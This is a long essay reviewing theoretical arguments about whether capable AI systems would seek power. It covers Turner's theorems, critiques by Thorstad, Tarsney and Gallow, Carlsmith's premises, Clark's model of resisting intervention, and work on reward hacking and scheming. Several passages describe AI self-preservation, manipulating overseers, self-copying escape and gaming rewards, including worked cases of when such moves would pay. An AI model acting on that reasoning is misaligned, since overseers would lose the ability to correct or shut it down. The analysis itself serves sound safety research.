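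The robot can end up in four places: the three rooms and the "off" state. There are 24 ways to assign them the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, and six of these give the highest reward to "off". A patient robot therefore switches itself off in a quarter of the cases and stays active in the rest. The result is the same for any four different rewards, or if we assume only that each place is equally likely to be the best.

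In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) do the same count for the video game Pac-Man. The player can walk into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and dying is best in two of them.

The general theorem compares the options open to an agent in different states. If the futures open in one state include a relabelled copy of all those open in another, the first state has at least as much power under most reward functions. At a fork whose branches never rejoin, taking the branch with more options is also optimal at least as often as taking the other. These conditions are hard to meet exactly, so Turner and his colleagues prove a further result for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. For these agents, only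 the places where they can stay matter. Shutdown is a single place they can't leave, so they tend to avoid it if they could end up in at least two others.

The agent has to be patient. With γ = 0, the robot considers only its next state, either "off" or the corridor, so "off" is best half the time however many rooms lie beyond. An action that leads to more power is also not always more likely to be best. Turner and his colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is best for only a third of random goals.

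These are theorems about optimal agents in small, fully observable worlds. Turner and his colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. Their stronger claim, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, is a conjecture.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems are seldom optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument needs only a retargetable agent, meaning one where changing its goal, or whatever else steers its decisions, can change which outcome it brings about. Suppose the robot settles for any place with a reward above some threshold and picks at random among those that qualify. It still ends up at "Off" in only a quarter of cases, because "Off" is one place among four. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot built to switch itself off regardless of its reward function, because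 that robot isn't retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli also strengthen the result. If each goal that favours shutdown can be rearranged into *n* different goals that favour staying active, and no two shutdown goals share any of these rearrangements, then at least *n* times as many goals favour staying active as favour shutdown. For the robot, *n* is 3.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the link between capability and power-seeking with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep-learning system for playing Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room, however its rewards are changed. A system that explores well can leave, and far more of the screens it could finish on are outside the room than inside. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, so the tendency to seek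 power should grow as systems improve. In 2022 they thought that training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, because agents could not learn anything as complicated as staying switched on against their designers' wishes.

Both papers treat the reward function as the trained agent's goal. Turner has since argued that reward shapes what a network learns but doesn't necessarily become its goal.

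### Thorstad's two objections to the counting

Thorstad challenges the count with a thought experiment. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the robot does something like counting sheep. It can move freely between these states but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the active robot still has three rooms, the best of the 100 places is in Dreamland 97 times out of 100, so the same count now makes shutdown look nearly certain instead of unlikely. By the formula, entering Dreamland also gives the robot a power of about 0.99, compared with 0.75 in the corridor.

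If this conclusion is right, engineers could make AI safe just by adding a Dreamland to each system. The more natural response is that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next, and would treat Dreamland much like being off. Thorstad is sympathetic to that response but points out that it abandons the argument from counting states. Once the agent's view of the states matters, their number alone doesn't determine what it would choose.

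He is right about that, and the original figure of one in four also depends on how the robot's end states are described, which the mathematics doesn't determine. Dividing each of the three rooms into 100 slightly different positions gives the robot 300 active end states, so "off" is best in one case in 301. If the robot cares only about whether it is on or off, "off" is best in one case in two.

Thorstad calls his other objection "motivational inertness". An agent acts on the goal it has, and the permutations of that goal play no part in its decisions. Suppose an agent values being off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will switch itself off, even though most rearrangements of those values would have kept it running. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), discusses whether the count might instead mean that the agent's designers could easily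 have given it one of the rearranged goals by mistake. But that is a claim about engineers and training, which are not part of the theorem.

His example is a man who meets an old lady and can help her across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those values to the four options, 18 make him a criminal, the same proportion as the rearrangements that kept the robot switched on. Nobody would conclude from this that he has a 75 per cent chance of committing a crime, or that he was lucky to turn out decent.

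The comparison works better for robbery than for shutdown. Parents and teachers put a lot of effort into making robbery unattractive, but an engineer who rewards a robot for finished maps has usually not thought about how much it should value being off. The robot can't draw maps while it is off, so staying on helps with its actual goal, without any rearranging. Turner and Tadepalli mention a robot cartographer too, and say people would want it to keep itself running. Thorstad's objection undermines any attempt to turn the count into a probability, but most jobs are easier for a machine that is on, and that doesn't depend on the count.

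### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney tries to state what is right in the idea without relying on a particular kind of environment or on goals defined as a sum of rewards over time. His agent moves through a decision tree, where the agent chooses the branch at some points and chance decides at others, until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. Each plan produces a lottery, which gives every outcome some probability. The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and follows the plan with the highest expected utility. In the rough sense Tarsney starts from, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

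He represents ignorance about goals with a "random agent", whose utilities come from some probability distribution. Any distribution is allowed if it favours no outcome over another, rules out no set of utilities, and makes it practically certain that the agent prefers some outcome to another. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent chooses between two options, one of which gives it more power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to take that option as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every permitted distribution.

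"A wider range of lotteries" can itself mean several things. Tarsney defines four kinds of power and proves a different result for each.

| Kind of power | Option X gives more power than option Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers all the lotteries in a relabelled copy of Y, and others too | Weak only |
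| Permuted interiority | X extends a relabelled copy of Y in every direction | Strict |

The first case is inclusion, where one option offers everything another does and more. For example, one option might guarantee outcome A, while another lets the agent choose between A and B. If agents' preferences are random, half prefer B and take the second option. The other half prefer A, which they can get either way, so they choose between the options at random. Three in four agents therefore take the option with more power.

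Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option gives each a probability of one third, while another lets the agent raise any one of them to 40 per cent and leaves the other two at 30. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others does better with the second option and so takes it. In real life, all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come closest to this second option.

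Relabelling allows comparisons between options that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the result. In Tarsney's counterexample, the first option gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The second offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B in the first option gives (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which the second option includes along with an extra choice. That extra choice doesn't help an agent that prefers A to B, so it still takes the first option. An agent that prefers B takes the second, so the odds are even.

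Permuted interiority avoids such ties, but it still can't guarantee what a particular agent will choose. Suppose one option gives C a probability of 80 per cent and A and B 10 per cent each, while another lets the agent pick any lottery that gives A at least 70 per cent. A randomly chosen agent is more likely to choose the second option, but an agent that cares only about C will choose the first.

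### Whether the results are trivial

Gallow has complained that some definitions of power make it useful by definition, such as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up. Tarsney admits that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they also affect what an agent will risk, because an agent that strictly prefers more power will accept some chance of a bad outcome to get it.

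The example with the 40 per cent option shows how much risk an agent would accept for the power to adjust the odds. Suppose an agent values A at 1 and the other two outcomes at 0. The even lottery is worth 0.33 to it and the adjustable one 0.40, so it would accept up to a one-in-six chance of ending up with nothing to get the adjustable lottery. An agent that values both A and B at 1 and C at 0 gains less, because the adjustable lottery is worth 0.70 to it and the even one 0.67. It would accept a risk of just under 5 per cent.

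The results also cover several items on Bostrom's list. If an agent is destroyed, only one lottery is left, set by what the world does without it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as many options as destruction. Free information never removes an option either, since the agent can ignore it. Tarsney thinks the case for resources requires more idealisation, because few resources help with every goal.

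Thorstad's charge of motivational inertness also does not apply to absolute convergence, which holds for any goal that ranks one outcome above another. That includes the agent's actual goal, so the claim does not depend on which goals the agent might have had instead. But the condition for absolute convergence is very demanding. Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, and then neither inclusion nor interiority ranks the options. Tarsney adds that an agent might dislike seeking power. If that is possible, no form of power is absolutely convergent, though he suspects that weaker forms of convergence would still hold. Someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it.

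### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no single scale of power can rank every pair of options and predict which one a random agent is more likely to take.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out one, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets an expected value of 1 from the veto, because it can rule out the only bad outcome, and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost.

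Random agents will mostly take the veto if most of them are easy to please, and the boost if most are hard to please. Both populations meet Tarsney's conditions, so a scale that ranked either option higher would be wrong about one of the populations. Predicting the choice requires knowing how the agents came to have their goals. This is close to Thorstad's complaint about the missing engineers, but here it follows from a theorem.

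### Agents close to absolute power

The difficulty shrinks when one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so no other position is better for any goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a slight change in the available lotteries changes an option's value only slightly.

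How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on what it already has. The hard-to-please agent with a boost has an even chance of getting what it wants, so it would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of total failure in exchange for absolute power. The easy-to-please agent with a veto is already certain of a good outcome, so it would risk nothing.

One person can have absolute power in this sense without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If the friends want different toppings and refuse to give way, one of them can be sure of getting a topping only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power means taking it from others.

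He expects the thesis to predict little about AI systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are nowhere near absolute power, and pursuing it is risky and rules out a quiet life. He expects it to predict much more about a system with a good chance of controlling nearly everything. This ties step 2 of the argument to step 5, the claim that such systems could succeed at scale. The more plausible someone finds it that a system could get close to absolute power, the more reason they have to expect systems to try for it.

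## Whether a system that benefits from power would go on to dominate people

Tarsney's random agent picks from a set of options, and nobody else has a claim on the power it takes. In the real world, most power already belongs to people, who tend to resist losing it. A system that would benefit from more power might still leave them alone, because the drawbacks of taking it would outweigh the benefits or because the system has other goals.

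### Carlsmith's six premises

The fullest attempt to close this gap is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives and carry them out. And they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith's argument is that by 2070:

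1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
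5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true. In April 2021 he put the chance of all six at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10. If all six premises were equally likely, each would only have to rise from 61 to 68 per cent for the overall chance to double.

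Premises 3 to 5 connect the usefulness of power to control over people. They rest on Carlsmith's hypothesis that agents capable of strategic planning will, by default, have an incentive to gain and keep power. This incentive can be outweighed by other considerations, but premise 3 is that engineers will struggle to build useful systems in which it always is. Premise 4 is that some systems will act on the incentive, and premise 5 is that they will succeed.

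The phrase "any input" makes the argument harder to refute by observation. A system could behave well in almost every situation and still seek power in the few where it would benefit. An assistant that answers email has little to gain by seizing power, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with more at stake. But "any input" is also a very high standard for engineers to meet. A critic could agree that nobody will meet it and still doubt that the failures would be large, so the argument depends mostly on premise 4.

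Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking with ordinary accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against anyone trying to contain it. He worries about disempowerment that systems impose after people have lost control of them. He does not assume people should always keep power, so a town that willingly hands its budget to software falls outside his argument.

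### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The six premises do not include a claim that intelligent machines will enjoy ruling, but critics often attack that idea. The best-known critic to do so is the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a commenter quotes his complaint about people "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination" and objects that Pinker has not understood the other side. The objection is fair with regard to Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith, since the only goal of Omohundro's chess robot is to play chess. Pinker has a better point in calling the machine a "tool", because a system with no objective beyond its current task has little use for power, and Carlsmith assumes planning agents from the start.

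Pinker returned to the subject in 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), published in Quillette on 26 September, Pinker accepted that AI poses real dangers but warned that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), in which he called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. Pinker answered on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long essay on intelligence, consciousness, altruism and rationality that distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

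*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, presents Alexander and Pinker as closer than their tone suggests. In its account, both think AI is dangerous and want regulation, but neither wants a ban. Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 25 to 30 per cent, while Pinker dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Their remaining disagreement is about the nature of the machine. Alexander thinks it can have goals that its builders never intended, while Pinker describes intelligence as a mechanism and not an elixir.

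Pinker's description doesn't settle whether such a system would dominate people. A mechanism for reaching goals comes with neither ambitions nor scruples, which is roughly what Bostrom meant by orthogonality. Intelligence itself would be reassuring only if it improved an agent's goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss an argument of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine would threaten humanity only if it could reflect on its goals, and that such a machine would seek ethical coherence and might abandon a monstrous goal. Bales and colleagues answer that humans can also reflect on their goals, and some have still threatened large parts of humanity.

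### Three claims inside one thesis

Thorstad accepts that power is useful and asks how far agents would go to get it. He finds three claims in discussions of instrumental convergence:

- **Goal realization:** some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
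- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses bank robbery to show how much benefiting from power differs from being willing to dominate people. He very much wants to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes bends these scruples. Total control over humanity is a much bigger step than robbery, and he points out that most people find the prospect unappealing, not just unlikely to succeed.

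The comparison counts against inferring that an agent will do something from the fact that it would be useful to the agent. It does less to show that AI systems are safe, because Thorstad has scruples that machines may or may not share. He argues that proponents need to give reasons to think AI systems would lack these scruples. Showing that a system is misaligned is not enough, since one that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would threaten nobody.

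He describes two defects that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", the agent may give disempowerment a reasonable weight, but it values some other goal so much that achievable progress towards that goal outweighs the harm.

Suppose a system values complete success at its task at 1 and failure at 0, and leaving people in charge has an expected value of 0.9. If the system tries to take control, it has a 50% chance of succeeding, which would guarantee complete success at its task. If the attempt fails, people will switch the system off and it will fail at its task. The attempt has an expected value of only 0.5, so the system leaves people in charge even if it cares nothing for them.

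Now suppose people interfere so much that the system expects only 0.2 under their control. The attempt is then worthwhile for the system unless it counts people's disempowerment as a loss of at least 0.6. A system that underweighted this loss, counting it as 0.1, would go ahead. Success could also swamp the loss if it were worth 100 instead of 1, since even a loss of 50 would not then stop the system. Carlsmith's premise 4 therefore requires not only that the system have bad values, but also that it expect little from cooperation and have a reasonable chance of winning.

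### Avoiding shutdown and seizing control

Thorstad also argues that the best-known theorem about power-seeking, by Turner and colleagues, supports a claim at the wrong stage of the argument. Under most reward functions, the agents in that theorem avoid a shutdown state they could never leave. At most, he says, this suggests that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity is likely to resist shutdown. That would answer the objection that engineers can always switch a dangerous system off, but it gives no reason to think that the system has dangerous goals.

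Turner and his colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would harm everyone else by gathering resources. Thorstad considers two ways to support this. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open needs as many resources as it can get, partly so that people cannot use them to close those options. He replies that an agent can value options, as people do, without causing a catastrophe to preserve them. The second is that the agents seek power by definition, because they try to reach states from which they could achieve a lot. But an agent could want to reach such a state to benefit humanity or save the whales.

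He is right that the theorem does not establish that the agent would seek control over humanity. It establishes even less than he says, because the model contains no people. The agent avoids entering the "off" state, but nobody in the model is trying to put it there. Whether it would stop someone who tried depends on what the agent would have to give up to do so, which the theorem does not cover.

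However, resistance to shutdown matters more for domination than for the catastrophe Thorstad has in mind. A system that runs a city's heating and can stop anyone from switching it off already dominates the residents, even if it never seeks anything more.

### What randomly chosen desires would favour

To test the thesis, Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, will have desires, and that without careful design those desires amount to a random draw from all possible ones. He then asks which choices rationality would favour. His random draw meets three conditions: on average, Sia likes every possible world equally; her liking for any world is as likely to be above that average as below it; and how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another.

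Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three or more acts, some are more likely than others to be her favourite. Suppose two acts each lead to a known world, and a third is a coin toss between two further worlds. If Sia's liking for each world follows the same bell curve, the coin toss is seldom very good or very bad, because its value to her is the average of her liking for two worlds. It is her favourite about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for each of the others. This is a bias towards leaving less to chance. Gallow proves that the bias is limited. With three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being her favourite, and with four, at least 12.5 per cent.

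Gallow also finds that Sia tends to keep her present desires and to make choices that allow more choices later. The second tendency can be very strong. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for any of 99 others, today's prize has only a 1 in 100 chance of being her favourite, so she almost certainly waits. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

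A preference for more choices would endanger people only if getting rid of them gave Sia more choices, and Gallow doubts that it would. People might threaten her existence, but other agents who deliberate also force decisions on her, so a future without them might contain very few decisions. Wanting more choices can also lead her to take risks. Suppose Sia can either stop in safety or play Russian roulette, and faces the same decision again each time she survives. Most of the possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably pull it, all else being equal.

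He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote herself to gardening and still be unlikely to do either.

These results are weaker than Tarsney's partly because Gallow lets Sia care about what she does as well as how things turn out. She might not want to interrupt her calculation of pi to attack anyone, for example. Tarsney's simplest result requires one act to make possible every outcome that another does, and more. No act can do that in Gallow's setup, because each act has its own set of possible outcomes.

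A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that, over a long series of decisions, most agents with random desires would acquire technology and resources early and use them later. Gallow replied that Sia is more likely to choose such a plan because there are many of them, but less likely because they leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which effect would be larger. The commenter answered that comparing plans in pairs obscures how many share a first step. If nine of ten plans begin by improving technology, Sia will begin that way nine times out of ten even if all the plans are equally attractive. To remove both of Gallow's effects, the commenter proposed a world without chance, in which better technology makes each later action ten times as large without adding more actions.

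The answer in that world depends on Gallow's condition that how much Sia likes one outcome reveals nothing about how much she likes another. If the condition holds, a longer reach gives her different outcomes to choose from, but not a better selection. If she likes similar outcomes about equally, as most agents with recognisable goals would, small actions leave her among outcomes of nearly the same value, while a longer reach can take her to much better ones. Gallow's negative results therefore depend heavily on this condition.

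Bales and colleagues make a broader criticism of both sides. They argue that safety will depend on the goals systems actually have, which human intentions, training materials and technical limits will shape. Power might help with most possible goals but not with these, so the thesis could be true and still irrelevant. By the same reasoning, Gallow's random draw is weak evidence about a system trained for a purpose.

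### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow agrees with Bostrom that agents would tend to preserve their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires this. They distinguish taking suitable means to an end from choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means, because it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means required for any goal it has.

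A system might have the goal of surveying a stretch of seabed, which takes two days. On the first day it surveys as well as it can. That evening it can press a button to keep the goal, but it doesn't, and the goal lapses overnight. On the second day it stops work, but because it no longer has the goal, it is not neglecting the means to any of its goals. The survey is never finished, yet on this view the system was never irrational.

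The obvious objection concerns the first evening, when the system still wants the survey and knows that the button is the only way to get it. Gallow's model supports the objection, because Sia judges the future by the desires she has when she chooses. Suppose that she can pick either of two outcomes if she keeps her desires, but will certainly pick the second if she changes them. She is then comparing one possible future in which her desires change with the better of two in which they don't. If she is equally likely to rank any of the three highest, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

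The disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. If the goal is that a finished survey should exist, an agent that lets the goal lapse defeats it. On the other view, a goal guides an agent only while the agent has it, so letting it lapse is not a failure. But this second view would also seem to excuse any agent that carelessly lets itself die, since a dead agent has no goals to neglect.

If Rhyss and co-authors are right, they have shown only that a rational agent may give up its goals. A system could still keep its goals for other reasons. Their argument would matter for step 2, though, because it would remove one reason to expect every capable system to resist people who try to retrain it.

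### An incentive that comes from people's power to intervene

Clark argues for the incentive by considering one agent with one goal that takes time to achieve, so his case does not depend on counting or sampling goals. At any point people might stop the agent, restrict it or give it a different goal. Let *X* be how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, *v* the chance that somebody does, and *L* the expected loss from intervention. The agent then expects to achieve *X* − *vL*. If *X* is 100, *v* is 10 per cent and *L* is 50, it expects 95. Reducing the chance of intervention to 4 per cent would raise that to 98, whatever the goal is.

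Clark's claim avoids Gallow's finding that random desires do not favour survival. If a task takes a year, an agent that is switched off after a month will not finish it, however common or rare such tasks are. Tasks that finish almost at once, such as fetching the milk, give the agent almost no reason to avoid being switched off. Clark admits that his claim is close to true by definition once he has stated all its conditions. He also concedes to Gallow that the direction of the incentive is known but its size is not, so he makes no prediction. Hardware failures and rival agents also reduce what an agent expects to achieve, and the threat from people might be tiny by comparison.

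To test how easily AI models can work out the argument, Clark gave eight frontier models, each from a different developer, a bare list of its premises and asked what followed. Six of the eight derived the whole argument in most of their answers, and 60 of the 79 answers included the incentive to make intervention less likely or less damaging. In a pilot with slightly different wording, three models had stopped short of the full argument because the premises put the override outside the agent's control. The test shows that current models can produce this reasoning but, as Clark says, it does not establish what any deployed system wants.

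### When domination would pay

An agent with this incentive has several options, and Clark compares them with simply accepting the risk of intervention. It can make itself indispensable, influence the people who might intervene, or remove them. He gives the net gain from a response as

gain = *q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d*′ − *d*)

Here *q* is the chance that it works, Δ is how much of the expected loss it recovers, and *c* is its cost. *p* is the chance that it provokes an intervention, *d*′ is the expected loss from that intervention, and *d* is the loss the agent expected anyway (5 in the example above).

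Suppose a campaign of influence uses 0.5 units and has an even chance of recovering 3 of those 5 units, and that the agent would lose 60 if it provoked an intervention. If the chance of provoking one is 2 per cent, the campaign loses 0.1 on average, so the agent is better off complying. If the chance is 1 per cent, the campaign gains 0.45 on average. A small change in how well people detect manipulation can therefore determine whether the agent gains from manipulating them.

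Removing people is much harder to justify. The agent would lose the electricity, hardware and maintenance that they supply. If those are worth 30 units to it, removing people leaves it 25 units worse off, even if the attempt uses no resources and is certain to succeed. A nearly self-sufficient agent might instead lose only 1 unit by removing people, use 0.5 units in the attempt, and lose everything if it failed. On average, it would lose 6.4 units with a 90 per cent chance of success but gain 2.5 with a 99 per cent chance. Violent domination benefits only an agent that hardly needs people and is almost sure of winning, while quiet influence can benefit an agent well before it reaches that point.

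Clark sees the same pattern among people and firms. They almost never remove those they answer to, but they often lobby them, withhold information from them or become too important to replace. But his formula covers only a single round. An agent could spend years making people less watchful and itself less dependent on them, and only then find that removing them is to its advantage. He also mentions that an agent could escape more quietly by copying itself to independent hardware, where nobody could override it.

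Giving a system a benevolent objective does not necessarily prevent it from dominating people. If the goal is the total welfare of humanity, killing everyone would defeat it, but manipulating the few people who can override the system might not. Clark estimates that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people are in this position. If manipulation harms only them, the harm counts for at most about 2.5 millionths of total welfare, and any larger expected gain would outweigh it.

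That result needs strong assumptions. Welfare must add up across people, the most the system could achieve must be as large as humanity's entire welfare, and the manipulation must not spread beyond the overseers. The result also fails if living under unaccountable power harms everyone subject to it, as republican philosophers hold, because the objective would then count a loss for all 8.1 billion people rather than only for the few overseers. A strict rule against manipulating any overseer would also prevent the result. A designer who wants a benevolent system that does not dominate people therefore cannot rely on an objective that includes people's welfare but not their control over the system.

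Clark distinguishes a system that has earned people's trust from one that has captured them. In both cases people stop intervening, and an observer might see no difference. People whose trust has been earned have accurate information and could still intervene, but see no need to. A system that has captured people has arranged things so that they won't intervene.

The incentive can also reverse. Clark's argument applies only to an agent that sees no corrective value in human intervention, either as evidence about what its goal should be or as a way to catch its mistakes. Suppose the override carries a 10 per cent chance of an intervention that loses the agent 50 units, but also a 10 per cent chance of preventing an error that would have lost it 60. The agent is then 1 unit better off on average with the override in place, so it has a reason to protect the override.

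Clark guesses that training normally produces agents that see no such value, because developers train models against fixed rewards and do not build in uncertainty about the objective. He concedes that present evidence runs against this guess. He also notes that training on human feedback poses a difficulty for it, because such training consists of people catching the model's errors.

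## Whether training produces systems that pursue one goal at any cost

Clark's guess about training concerns step 4, and most of the theory so far is little help with that step. Gallow draws an agent's desires at random, and in Turner's theorem the agent's goal is a reward function. Developers instead adjust a network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and never write a goal into them.

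### How reward changes a network

Suppose a street-cleaning robot finds an empty can. Its network gives a 20 per cent probability to putting the can in a bin and 80 per cent to rolling past, and this time the robot happens to bin it. A supervisor presses a button, which sends a reward of 1 to the training program. The program works out how each weight affected the choice, then shifts the weights slightly to make the same choice more likely next time. In policy-gradient methods, which developers often use for language models, the size of the shift depends on how far the reward exceeded the usual one.

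A simplified version has one adjustable score, *z*, and the probability of binning the can is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). An update adds η*A*(1 − *p*) to *z*, where η is the step size and *A* is the excess reward. If both are 1, *z* rises from −1.39 to −0.59 and *p* rises from 20 to 36 per cent. If *A* is 2 instead, *p* rises to 55 per cent. The reward therefore affects how much one event changes the program, but in this setup the network never receives the reward as an input.

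The program also learns only from what the robot does. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing its own reward button on each attempt, there is about a 1 per cent chance that it will press it at least once in 10,000 attempts. Until it does, training cannot reinforce button-pressing, however large the reward would be.

### Why Turner thinks reward is not the target

Reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. Turner concluded from this in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target", meaning that a trained system need not want reward. When the robot binned the can, its network was presumably processing cans and bins, so training builds up habits of dealing with those. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward. If it cares about clean streets by then, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons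 instead of picking up litter.

Textbooks contain proofs that some learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs require the learner to explore far more than any real system could. A person whose brain learns from reward, for example, can still decline to try cocaine. He also does not accept that selecting systems for high reward must produce systems that want it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and most people care more about other things. Similarly, if all the litter in training happened to be red, training would favour a system that picks up red objects just as strongly as one that picks up litter.

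The robot could still be dangerous. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whose conversations with Turner helped shape the idea, pointed out that the robot would probably try to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from using the button to change its values. It would then be seeking power even though reward was not its goal. On Turner's argument, reward is no longer the obvious candidate for a system's one overriding goal, but training could still produce another.

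Some methods aim at reward. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued against Turner that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do this. Turner accepts that AIXI does, an idealised agent that searches through possible plans for the one with the most expected reward. He thinks the important factor in real systems is probably how much of their computation goes into this kind of search while they run.

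Turner also considers direct pursuit of reward by language models more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. His original argument assumed that a system early in reinforcement learning has not yet learned about reward, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that crave it. He would consider his prediction wrong if, across varied tasks, a system chose to leave the task undone for more reward rather than finish it for no extra reward more than 70 per cent of the time, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

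Most reward hacking doesn't meet that standard. An agent that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended way to pass, but it hasn't tampered with the score. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in far fewer than 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. That gives Turner only limited support, because rewriting the function is just one way to pursue reward. He concedes that nobody can yet test reliably why a model acted as it did, since different motives can produce the same behaviour.

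Turner now rejects using his theorem to predict how trained systems will behave. The theorem describes what is optimal under most reward functions. He says it is a mistake to treat this as a forecast of what training on a typical reward will produce, and that his first paper on power-seeking does so very strongly and the sequel less so. He also says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had warned him that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Ngo had also suggested that networks might turn out to be good at learning rules and bad at planning towards outcomes, whatever the reward. Turner argued back at the time and later called his failure to listen a serious error. He still thinks the results are informative about agents that already choose plans by their outcomes, such as how many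 diamonds each plan yields.

### Counting possible goals

Another way to predict what training produces is to count the goals a system might end up with. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith used an argument like this in a 2023 report on scheming, which means behaving well during training to gain power later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour during training would serve nearly all of them. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a much more specific goal. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible high-scoring models, so training seems likely to produce one.

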